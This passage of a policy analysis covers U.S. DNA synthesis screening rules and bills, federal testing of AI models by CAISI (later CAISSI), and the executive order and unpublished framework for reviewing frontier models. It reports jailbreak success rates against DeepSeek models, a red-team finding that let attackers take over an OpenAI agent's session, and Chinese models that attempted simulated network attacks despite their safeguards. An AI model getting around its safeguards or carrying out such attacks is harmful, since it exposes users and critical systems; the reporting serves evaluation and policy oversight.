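Most critics of the policy support screening, and their main complaint is that the policy leaves out private buyers. According to Wang Fang, Kevin Esvelt hopes that suppliers will respond by screening every customer, which would make it harder for a skilled person acting alone to obtain dangerous DNA. The policy calls for implementation that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no mechanism for doing this.

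How widely suppliers adopt the rule will depend on what they gain from it. A company that sells mainly to universities has a strong reason to qualify, but one with only private customers would pay for screening and gain little. According to the policy's preamble, responsible firms have already had to compete with others that skip safeguards. Many of the largest suppliers already screen. The funding condition will therefore probably have the most effect on companies that were already closest to complying, though even they will now face outside tests.

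Gigi Gronvall worries about benchtop synthesizers already in use. The controls apply only to new machines, and manufacturers are encouraged but not required to offer trade-ins or buy back old ones. The number of uncontrolled machines should fall as laboratories replace them, but the policy does not set a pace for replacement. Monrad and colleagues, who welcomed the policy as a big step, wrote the day after its release that, as far as they could tell, nobody was working full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

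The policy places the heaviest burden on NIST, whose duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Endy warned that the agency has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. Suppliers must use a screener that NIST has verified, so if the rule took effect on schedule before NIST had verified any, no supplier could comply and buyers would have nobody to buy from. A shortage of money would probably lead to a delay or a weaker test. NIST's earlier comparison of screening tools and its planned monthly benchmarks give it a head start. Esvelt also expects a lot of new work for universities' biosafety officers.

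A future president can also rewrite or cancel the policy. ARI warned of "policy whiplash between administrations", which would discourage companies from investing in screening. Although Biden and Trump both adopted the funding condition, the change of administration still left suppliers and universities waiting eighteen months for the new rules, from May 2025 to November 2026. One argument for executive policy is that it can adapt faster than a statute as technology changes, and this one calls for a review at least every four years. But a statute can leave the technical details to an agency, as ARI asked Congress to do.

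### The bills that would cover the whole market

Congress has the power to regulate sellers directly, whoever their customers are. An earlier bill, the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, was the first to propose mandatory screening standards, according to a two-page brief by ARI (2026). Its most prominent successor is S. 3741, which Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced on 29 January 2026. The full text is in the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). It differs from the 2026 policy in more than its coverage:

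| | 2026 screening policy | S. 3741 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duty | Buyers with federal life-science funding | Makers of DNA or RNA, and sellers of synthesizers, that supply people in the United States |
| Who writes the detailed rules | NIST | The Commerce Department, within a year of enactment |
| Shortest sequence screened | 50 nucleotides | Left to the Commerce Department |
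| Checks on suppliers | NIST tests screeners and suppliers | Audits, with adversarial tests at random intervals |
| Record-keeping | At least eight years | No requirement in the text |
| Reports to law enforcement | Required for flagged orders | No requirement in the text |
| Penalties | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility, fraud liability | Court orders; damages of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for others |
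| Review | At least every four years | At least every two years |
| Who can repeal it | The executive branch | Congress |

Under the bill, the privately funded company in the example would be treated the same as the university, because the duty would fall on whoever sold the gene. The foreign laboratory's position is less clear. The bill would cover a supplier that sold to people in the United States, wherever the supplier was located, but it does not specify whether that supplier would also have to screen orders from other countries. An American company that sold only abroad would not be covered.

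The bill includes provisions meant to limit the burden on ordinary research. Suppliers could offer faster review to accredited universities and other institutions with a good record. Clearly harmless products would be exempt from customer checks, and suppliers could ask the government for help with ambiguous results. A supplier that failed an audit would have a grace period to correct the problem before losing its approved status.

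Unlike the policy, the bill does not require suppliers to keep records or report suspicious orders to law enforcement. The Commerce Department might add these requirements by regulation, but a supplier could challenge them in court as going beyond the statute. This is a serious omission in a bill meant to be stronger than the policy, because investigators might need those records after an attack.

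The House counterpart, H.R. 10197, also has bipartisan support. Its stated purpose is to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", according to *H.R. 10197 (119th) Policy Lenses* (2026), a page on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup. The phrase "foreign commerce" leaves room to regulate exports, which S. 3741 addresses less clearly. NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to combine them into one that covers every supplier, reseller and synthesizer manufacturer, for sales to both American and foreign customers. NTI wants the Commerce Department to write the rules and NIST to test the screeners, including on sequences designed with AI.

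Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks are among the suppliers that endorse S. 3741, according to the Office of Senator Cotton. Their support is credible but self-interested, because companies that already pay for screening would benefit if their competitors had to pay for it too. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, among the risks for screening policy.

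The widest public appeal for a law is an open letter of 3 June 2026, signed by AI and DNA companies, Nobel laureates and former national security officials. In the full text, printed by the biotechnology magazine GEN as *Open Letter* (2026), the signatories call the evidence on AI's present contribution to biological threats "genuinely mixed". They argue that scientists recognized the case for screening decades ago, so it does not depend on any particular view of AI.

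The signatories' most specific request is that suppliers record synthesis orders and sequence data even when no individual sequence raises concern, so that investigators can trace a threat that got through screening. They add that people are less likely to misuse orders they know are traceable. They asked Congress to act "this session" and suggested that states consider their own rules, based on existing federal and industry guidelines. California's Assembly Bill 1864 proposed similar requirements. The Scientist's opinion article *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* credits California for acting but argues that different rules in each state would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

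Congress has not acted on the letter's main request. S. 3741 went to the Senate Commerce Committee in January, and PolicySoup's *S. 3741 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026) showed it still there in June. H.R. 10197, introduced on 31 August, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In mid-November NTI was still urging Congress to pass a law, aiming for early in the next Congress. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

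A narrower bill, H.R. 3029, has made more progress. The House passed it in July 2026, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. The text in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) document archive directs NIST to do research to support screening standards but places no obligation on suppliers. The version as introduced, reproduced on Congress.wiki, would authorize $5 million a year for this work from 2026 to 2030. That would only partly address the complaint about unfunded duties, because the money would come out of sums already authorized for NIST's laboratories and Congress would still have to appropriate it.

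### Can suppliers warn one another?

The Action Plan proposed a channel for sharing data about suspicious customers, but there is still no public evidence that it exists. The Wilson Center had found none by August 2026, and neither NTI nor the Congressional Research Service describes such a channel in its account of the November policy.

Under the new reporting rules, an FBI analyst could notice a pattern if several suppliers or their screeners report the same customer. But a supplier that refuses a customer reports this only to the government, so the next supplier the customer contacts may not know about the refusal. A screener that serves many suppliers could spot some repeated attempts if its contracts and privacy rules allow it to compare their orders.

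S. 3741 comes closest to a detailed plan for sharing order information. Suppliers would have to be able to submit information about potentially dangerous orders to a shared system, run by the Commerce Department or an independent organization it chooses. The system would look for orders split among several suppliers. It would have to protect privacy, and the bill would exempt customer information from public-records requests, which addresses the worry about commercial secrets. The system is narrower than the one the Action Plan described, because it matches orders and would not necessarily tell suppliers about customers who gave a false identity or whom another company had turned away.

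## What has the federal testing center examined in AI models, and what did it find?

The federal testing center, CAISI, has published useful measurements of how well AI models attack computers and how far Chinese models trail American ones, but very little about biological weapons. Its clearest biology result since the Action Plan comes from a July 2026 report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2. That test measured how readily models answer sensitive questions but did not check whether the answers were right.

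### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

On 3 June 2025, Lutnick announced the center's first name change, from the AI Safety Institute to CAISI. In an opinion article the next day, Carvao (2025) saw a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". He found Lutnick's statement somewhat contradictory because it promised to uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators.

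The center changed its name a second time in the autumn of 2026. It published a report under its old name on 17 September. By 12 October, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name matches an executive order in which President Trump renamed AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's rush to carry out that order. Some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

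The center's mandate has hardly changed, as the tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely follow the list that SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, summarized in 2025. The center is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security. It should concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign AI systems and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. That last task could make other countries less willing to treat the center as a neutral judge of risk.

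Control of the center has changed more than its tasks have. Reuters, relaying a report in The Information, wrote that about six months earlier Lutnick had asked two White House officials to help manage the center: Michael Kratsios, the science adviser who had signed the Action Plan, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters also wrote that the administration now planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

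### Access by agreement

The center cannot order a company to hand over a model, so it depends on cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI work voluntarily with both the center and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), according to UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Microsoft has also signed agreements with both governments, partly to test its frontier models and assess its safeguards, according to its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* quotes Chris Fall, the center's director at the time, as saying that such agreements would help it "scale our work in the public interest".

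Cooperation with AI companies gives the center access that ordinary customers cannot get. For its 2026 capability tests, the center used versions of three American models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. Those safeguards can make a model refuse tasks it is able to do, so it appears less capable than it is. If a company ended its agreement, the government could still buy access to the public version but would probably lose access to the version without those safeguards.

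The center can test Chinese open-weight models and publish the results without an agreement with their developers. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models from a public website and ran them on its own servers.

The center also draws on other parts of government, because much of the expertise on weapons lies outside the Commerce Department. In November 2024 it formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members came from four other departments: Defense, including the National Security Agency; Energy, including ten national laboratories; Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency; and Health and Human Services, through the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies. They develop tests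 and assess risks together, and probe models for weaknesses. Their subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks and conventional military abilities.

The TRAINS taskforce is well placed to test for biological risk. Judging whether a model's answer would really help a weapons program requires someone who knows how such programs succeed or fail, and NIST specializes in measurement. But NIST's list of the center's publications includes no TRAINS assessment of any model. The taskforce may have done a great deal of work that it cannot release, so outsiders cannot judge its work.

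### How evaluators look for dangerous abilities

Evaluators switch off as many safeguards as they can to measure what a model can do, and they test the public version to measure how well its safeguards limit what it will do for an ordinary user. They need both measurements because a weak model with no safeguards may be less dangerous than a strong model with imperfect ones.

The cheapest method is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring guide. On 28 October 2026, Scale AI, which builds AI tests for companies and governments, released DualChem, the first benchmark from a research agreement that it and the center had announced in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts compiled the 600 questions and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).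 DualChem concentrates on realistic questions whose answers could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, whereas earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models generally answered about half correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Their ratings of how serious a question was varied a lot compared with the experts' ratings. Even when a model recognized that a question might be dual-use, it usually answered. The researchers found no increase in refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, although they had expected one.

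The accuracy figures do not easily show how dangerous a model is. A model that is wrong a third of the time could mislead a novice, who cannot tell which answers are wrong. But a real user can ask again, rephrase or check the answer elsewhere, which a benchmark does not allow for. As FedScoop describes it, DualChem also has no comparison group, so it cannot show how well the same person would have done with a search engine. FedScoop defines uplift as help beyond what the user already knows, which a good chemistry textbook also provides.

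A score on 600 questions is also only an estimate of ability on the many similar questions that could be asked. NIST's guidance AI 800-3, as summarized by the trade news site ExecutiveGov, recommends distinguishing the score from that broader ability. If the DualChem questions were a random sample, a score of 67% would imply a success rate of roughly 63% to 71% on all such questions. Experts chose them deliberately, so the real uncertainty is larger. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments by March 2026, acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

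Evaluators can also set agent tasks, in which they give a model tools and a goal and let it work through many steps on its own. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete. Evaluators record how far the model gets and how often it finishes.

The simulation is more realistic than a quiz, but it has no defenders, imposes no penalty for setting off alarms and contains a deliberate way in. Agent tasks also suit cyberattacks better than biology, because a cyberattack happens entirely on computers and can be fully simulated. A biological project depends on equipment, living material and practical skill, so a software agent can be tested only on the planning and analysis.

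**Expert red-teaming.** In red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries and look for weaknesses without a fixed script. NIST's work with OpenAI is a public example, though it concerned security, not weapons. According to CyberScoop, the work uncovered two previously unknown flaws in an OpenAI agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers initially thought other protections made the flaws harmless, but researchers then found that an attacker could combine the flaws with a known technique to take control of the agent's session.

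Red teaming can prove that a model has a weakness, but a failed attempt proves much less, because other experts with more time might succeed. Results also depend on who does the testing, which makes it hard to compare models.

The most direct method is an **uplift study**. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task, but only one group may use the AI model. The uplift is the difference in success between the groups. For safety, the task must be a harmless substitute for the dangerous one.

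Suppose 100 novices attempt a task, half with the internet alone and half with the internet and an AI model. If 20 of the 50 without the model succeed and 30 of the 50 with it do, the uplift is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point to 39. A study this small cannot distinguish a negligible effect from a very large one. Larger studies are slow and expensive, and developers may release several better models before one is finished.

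Researchers must also decide whether to judge a model by its users' average score or their best one. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an early 2025 trial of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company treated a score of 80% as a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse. One employee using the model scored 91%, but the average was below 80%. The average is more reliable, but the best score may matter more for catastrophic risk, since a single successful attacker could cause a catastrophe.

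Another difficulty is that a new model will appear to add less if the comparison group is allowed to use older AI models, as any real attacker could. This comparison correctly measures what one more release changes, but it can hide a large rise in risk over several releases.

The center has begun to address these choices. On 24 November 2026, it published a draft of recommended practices for such evaluations, SP 2400-801, and asked for comments by 22 February 2027 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Sixteen months after the Action Plan called for evaluations of weapons risks, the federal guidance on the most relevant kind of evaluation was still a draft.

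### What the center has published

| Model | Published | What the tests measured | Biology or chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | November and December 2024 | Biology, cyber skill, software development | Research skill in biology |
| Several DeepSeek models | September 2025 | General ability, cost, security, censorship | Not among the main findings |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | General ability | Not among the main findings |
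| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | General ability, cyber skill, security, safeguards | Refusals and detail, not accuracy |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Cyber skill | None |
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | Cyber skill | None |

The center and UK AISI jointly tested the two models in 2024, before Anthropic and OpenAI released them. The tests included questions about practical biology research, which measure general scientific skill and only indirectly the ability to help with a weapon. NIST's list contains no comparable report on an American model since then. Later reports include American models only for comparison with Chinese ones. The center has therefore published more about models it can download without permission than about the most capable ones.

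In September 2025, the center reported that DeepSeek's models were less capable and less secure than leading American models. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The center also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives more often. The Action Plan had requested this sort of study of foreign systems, but the report did little to show whether DeepSeek could help someone make a biological weapon.

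In April 2026, the center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the model was the most capable Chinese one the center had assessed by then.

#### How the center measures a lead in months

To compare models, the center borrows a method from school examinations. It assigns each model an ability *a* and each question a difficulty *d*, and chooses the values that best fit all the results. On the scale it uses for its charts, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

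*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *a*)/400))

A model has an even chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty matches its ability. If its ability is 400 points above the question's difficulty, the odds are ten to one, or about a 91% chance. The center can then measure a Chinese model's lag as the time between its release and that of the first American model to reach its score.

The method summarizes results from many tests, and for GLM-5.2 it used 15 benchmarks and 35 models. But it gives each model a single ability score across all subjects, so readers can't tell from a model's overall rank how well it does in biology. An overall lag of eight months could be two months in one subject and a year in another.

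#### GLM-5.2

The fullest of the recent reports is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The Beijing company Z.ai released the model for anyone to download on 16 June 2026, and the center judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. It was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as skilled at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In separate tests, UK AISI reached a similar conclusion about its cyber skill.

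The report shows the value of independent testing. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests. The center found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that no developer could have trained on.

The gap between countries also varied widely by subject. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, they scored 91.4% and 92.9%, a difference within the margin of error. Most strong models now score so high on GPQA that it barely distinguishes them, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the American lead in cyber skill extends to scientific knowledge. In biology, testing American models may therefore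 give less of the early warning it was meant to provide under the Action Plan.

The center tested GLM-5.2's safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber questions, but none of ten agent tasks that involved developing an attack. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. Graders measured detail by counting relevant terms in each answer, so a wrong answer could count against the model as much as a correct one. The center notes that this benchmark does not assess accuracy.

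The center compared the models as people would use them. The American models had their developers' extra filters, while GLM-5.2 had only its built-in refusals, because a person who downloads it gets nothing more. The center adds that anyone running an open-weight model can circumvent its safeguards, so the test figures represent a minimum level of risk. The biology test did not measure the models' underlying knowledge, which is the most important factor for open-weight models.

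#### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

In July 2026 the American and British institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their results on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and shortly before the date set for releasing its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers computer attacks only:

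| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself if someone gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the same attack, two of them in six or seven attempts out of ten.

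The two institutes call these results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber skill only on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on that benchmark in this evaluation and 21.4% in the center's own report two weeks earlier, so results can vary slightly even when the model and the benchmark stay the same.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and later released its weights. On 17 September the center published an assessment of the model's cyber abilities. It found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for the model was 54.4%, according to the journalists Baptista and Chen. If that figure is comparable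 with the center's, the best Chinese open-weight model's score more than doubled within about two months of GLM-5.2's release. The assessment covered cyber skill, so it added nothing to the public evidence on biology.

### How much is public about biological risk?

Most of the public evidence on biological risk comes from AI companies and independent researchers. CSIS collected the main results from the first half of 2025. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In April, researchers from SecureBio, MIT and other institutions reported that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. By July, OpenAI was applying stricter biological safeguards to a new agent as a precaution.

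These findings are old for this field, and current models are much more capable. Many of the findings also come from companies that chose the test, the pass mark and what to publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2025 that a DeepSeek model had performed worse than almost any other in his company's biological safety tests. He may well have been right, but he was describing a competitor's model, and a federal test of it with published methods would have been stronger evidence.

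There is good reason to keep some results secret, since an attacker could use a detailed account of where a model helps with a weapon to find the most useful answers. But a government can publish scores without publishing the questions, as the center did when it compared how often models answered sensitive biological queries. It could also publish scores for accuracy, or for how much models help people with a harmless substitute task, and name the American models as well as the Chinese ones.

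In a letter of 26 June 2026, Senator Ted Budd (2026) responded to reports that the center had been told to stop publishing its test findings, and asked the White House to let it publish where possible. The center did not stop entirely, since the reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all came out later.

NIST's list also includes no tests of biological design tools, which are specialized AI models that work with genetic sequences or proteins instead of conversation. One example is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, Stanford University and Nvidia announced in February 2025. CSIS recommended that the center test the most advanced of these tools with help from TRAINS, because they could eventually contribute to new or more harmful pathogens and few have any safeguards. Access is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since researchers share many of these tools openly and the center could download them,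 as it did GLM-5.2. Money and specialist staff may be harder to find. CSIS warned in 2025 that the administration was proposing to cut the budgets of NIST and the center.

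## Who decides what happens after a model is tested?

Usually the developer decides. The Action Plan gave federal testers no power over a model's release, and Executive Order 14409, the main order on the subject since then, states that it does not create one. The order assigns the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, to identify the AI models most capable of cyberattacks. Yet about ten days after President Trump signed it, the government pushed Anthropic into withdrawing a model already on sale. Officials therefore have more influence over companies than the order suggests, but no settled procedure for using it.

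### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. The immediate cause was Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back because it could expose weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026). The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

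1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold score.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting White House advisers, CISA and the military, determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask about a model they are still building.
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
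4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early, mainly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. An earlier draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

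Only the last two steps require the developer's consent. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), objected that the NSA applies the label using "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The label carries no legal penalty, and a company that receives it can still decline to hand over the model.

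Under Section 3(c), this process does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause limits what officials can do under that section but leaves their powers under other laws intact. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept a model for longer than 30 days.

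According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the process could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The time limit would be a particular problem for biology. Testers can run a cyber benchmark in days, but a randomized study of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work could easily take longer than a month.

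### Is there a similar process for biological risk?

The order does not mention biology. It sets no biological benchmark or threshold and names no official to decide when a model is too helpful to someone trying to make a weapon. A model could therefore raise serious biological concerns without becoming a covered frontier model.

The cyber threshold will probably catch many of the models that matter for biology, because the strongest general-purpose models tend to be strong in many subjects. Officials would have access to those models, but the order would not require them to test anything except cyber skill. Specialized tools for designing proteins or genetic sequences would almost certainly fall below the threshold, since they cannot attack computers.

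The framework that agencies wrote to carry out the order may be broader. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. Officials could reasonably count help with biological weapons as a national security risk, but the White House has not published the framework, so it is unknown whether they do.

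The framework also excludes open-weight models, although The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) cites people familiar with the discussions as saying that officials might add them later. This gap is significant because a check before release matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. The developer of a closed model can still add filters or withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous.

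A process for handling biological risks may yet follow. In October 2026, a new White House task force on AI adopted its charter and asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on three areas of risk, including "biosecurity and dual-use applications". *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has 120 days to answer its questions, which would take it to mid-February 2027. For now, the closest thing to such a process is CAISI's voluntary testing. CAISI can measure a biological risk and tell the developer about it, but no rule determines what should happen next.

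The Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 went further on biology in one respect, by requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, including tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain. It based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry. The order did not let officials block a release either, and Trump later revoked it.

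### The NSA, CAISI and the right to publish

Under the Action Plan, CAISI was to lead the evaluation of frontier models, but Order 14409 gives the central decision to the NSA. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) highlights the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST, CAISI's parent. NIST is to be consulted through the Secretary of Commerce, whom the drafters added to the list of officials to consult only after the May version.

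The NSA is a sensible choice for judging cyberattacks, which it understands better than almost any other organization, but it has no comparable reputation in biology. It may also want to use the models it assesses, and so may weigh their dangers differently from an agency that only measures them. Three days after the order, Trump signed a separate memorandum, NSPM-11, directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The Congressional Research Service notes that the review period gives agencies time to look for offensive as well as defensive uses of a model.

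Later in June, Senator Ted Budd wrote the letter mentioned earlier about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. The letter, published in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), does not identify who gave the instruction. Budd supported the NSA's role but wanted CAISI to work alongside it. He argued that published evaluations help other American researchers and warn businesses about insecure Chinese models.

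CAISI was publishing reports on Chinese models again in July, so any halt was either brief or partial. A ban on publishing assessments of new American models would explain this pattern. A simpler explanation is that CAISI can download Chinese models without asking anyone. The published reports are not enough to tell which is right.

Others object to how much the order leaves to one official. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish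 the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

This proposal would make a short review slower and more expensive, but it would resolve much of the tension between secrecy and accountability, because the assessors could examine a classified test without revealing it. It would help the public and allied governments less, since they would have to trust the assessors instead of the NSA.

Authority has since moved closer to the White House. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, one of the three agencies responsible for the benchmark, has no visible part in the new task force. The plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House is another sign of this shift.

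### What is known about the unpublished framework?

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August 2026 but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). A few days later, officials presented it to selected companies but did not let them scan or photograph it (Axios, *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed what it left unclear.

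Most of what the public knows about the framework therefore comes from people who attended the meetings. They told Axios that the government would keep submitted models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log every use. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the models. These officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which makes the results more relevant to the final product but leaves less time to fix serious problems.

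The definition of a covered model is much less precise. One source told Axios that the government was essentially relying on companies to know when they were building a frontier model.

#### The case for secrecy

Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* explains that publishing the benchmark would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model to get a particular score, which would make the test useless. Companies also want confidentiality because they are handing over unreleased products that competitors and foreign governments would like to steal.

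These are good reasons to protect the test questions, the detailed results and the models, but weaker reasons to withhold the rules of the process. The order requires a classified benchmark but does not require the framework to be secret. The White House could keep the questions secret and still publish which kinds of risk it tests for, how long each stage takes and how it selects trusted partners.

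#### The case against it

According to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secrecy and voluntary compliance make each other worse, because outsiders could see which companies were ignoring voluntary rules if the rules were public, and a court could at least examine how officials applied secret rules if they were mandatory.

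Secrecy also favors the largest companies, because smaller ones cannot prepare for a review when only their larger competitors have read the criteria. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right has asked the government to publish the framework.

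The public mainly loses information about how dangerous the models are. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warned that if companies were building or testing harmful capabilities, "we wouldn't know". Companies publish some of their own test results, but nobody outside the process can compare them with the government's.

Allied governments have a similar problem. When the administration completed the framework, it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that in September, the White House asked the two companies to hold off on giving new models to Britain's AI Security Institute because it first wanted to make sure US systems were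 secure.

By 11 October the administration had dropped that request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph. British testers can again examine American models before release if the developers agree. The British institute's own tests give the American results some outside scrutiny, but the institute cannot check how the NSA scored a model on a classified benchmark. Its early access also depends on the goodwill of both the companies and the White House.

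### What can the government do if a model fails?

No public rule defines what counts as failing a test. Under Order 14409, a high score makes a model eligible for early government access, and the order sets no other consequence.

Suppose CAISI tested an unreleased American model and found that it made novices far more successful at a harmless substitute for a dangerous biological task. Officials could show the developer the evidence and ask for stronger safeguards or a delay. They could also refuse to buy the model or warn the public. The developer would probably cooperate, because it would not want to release a product after such a warning and needs a good relationship with Washington. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

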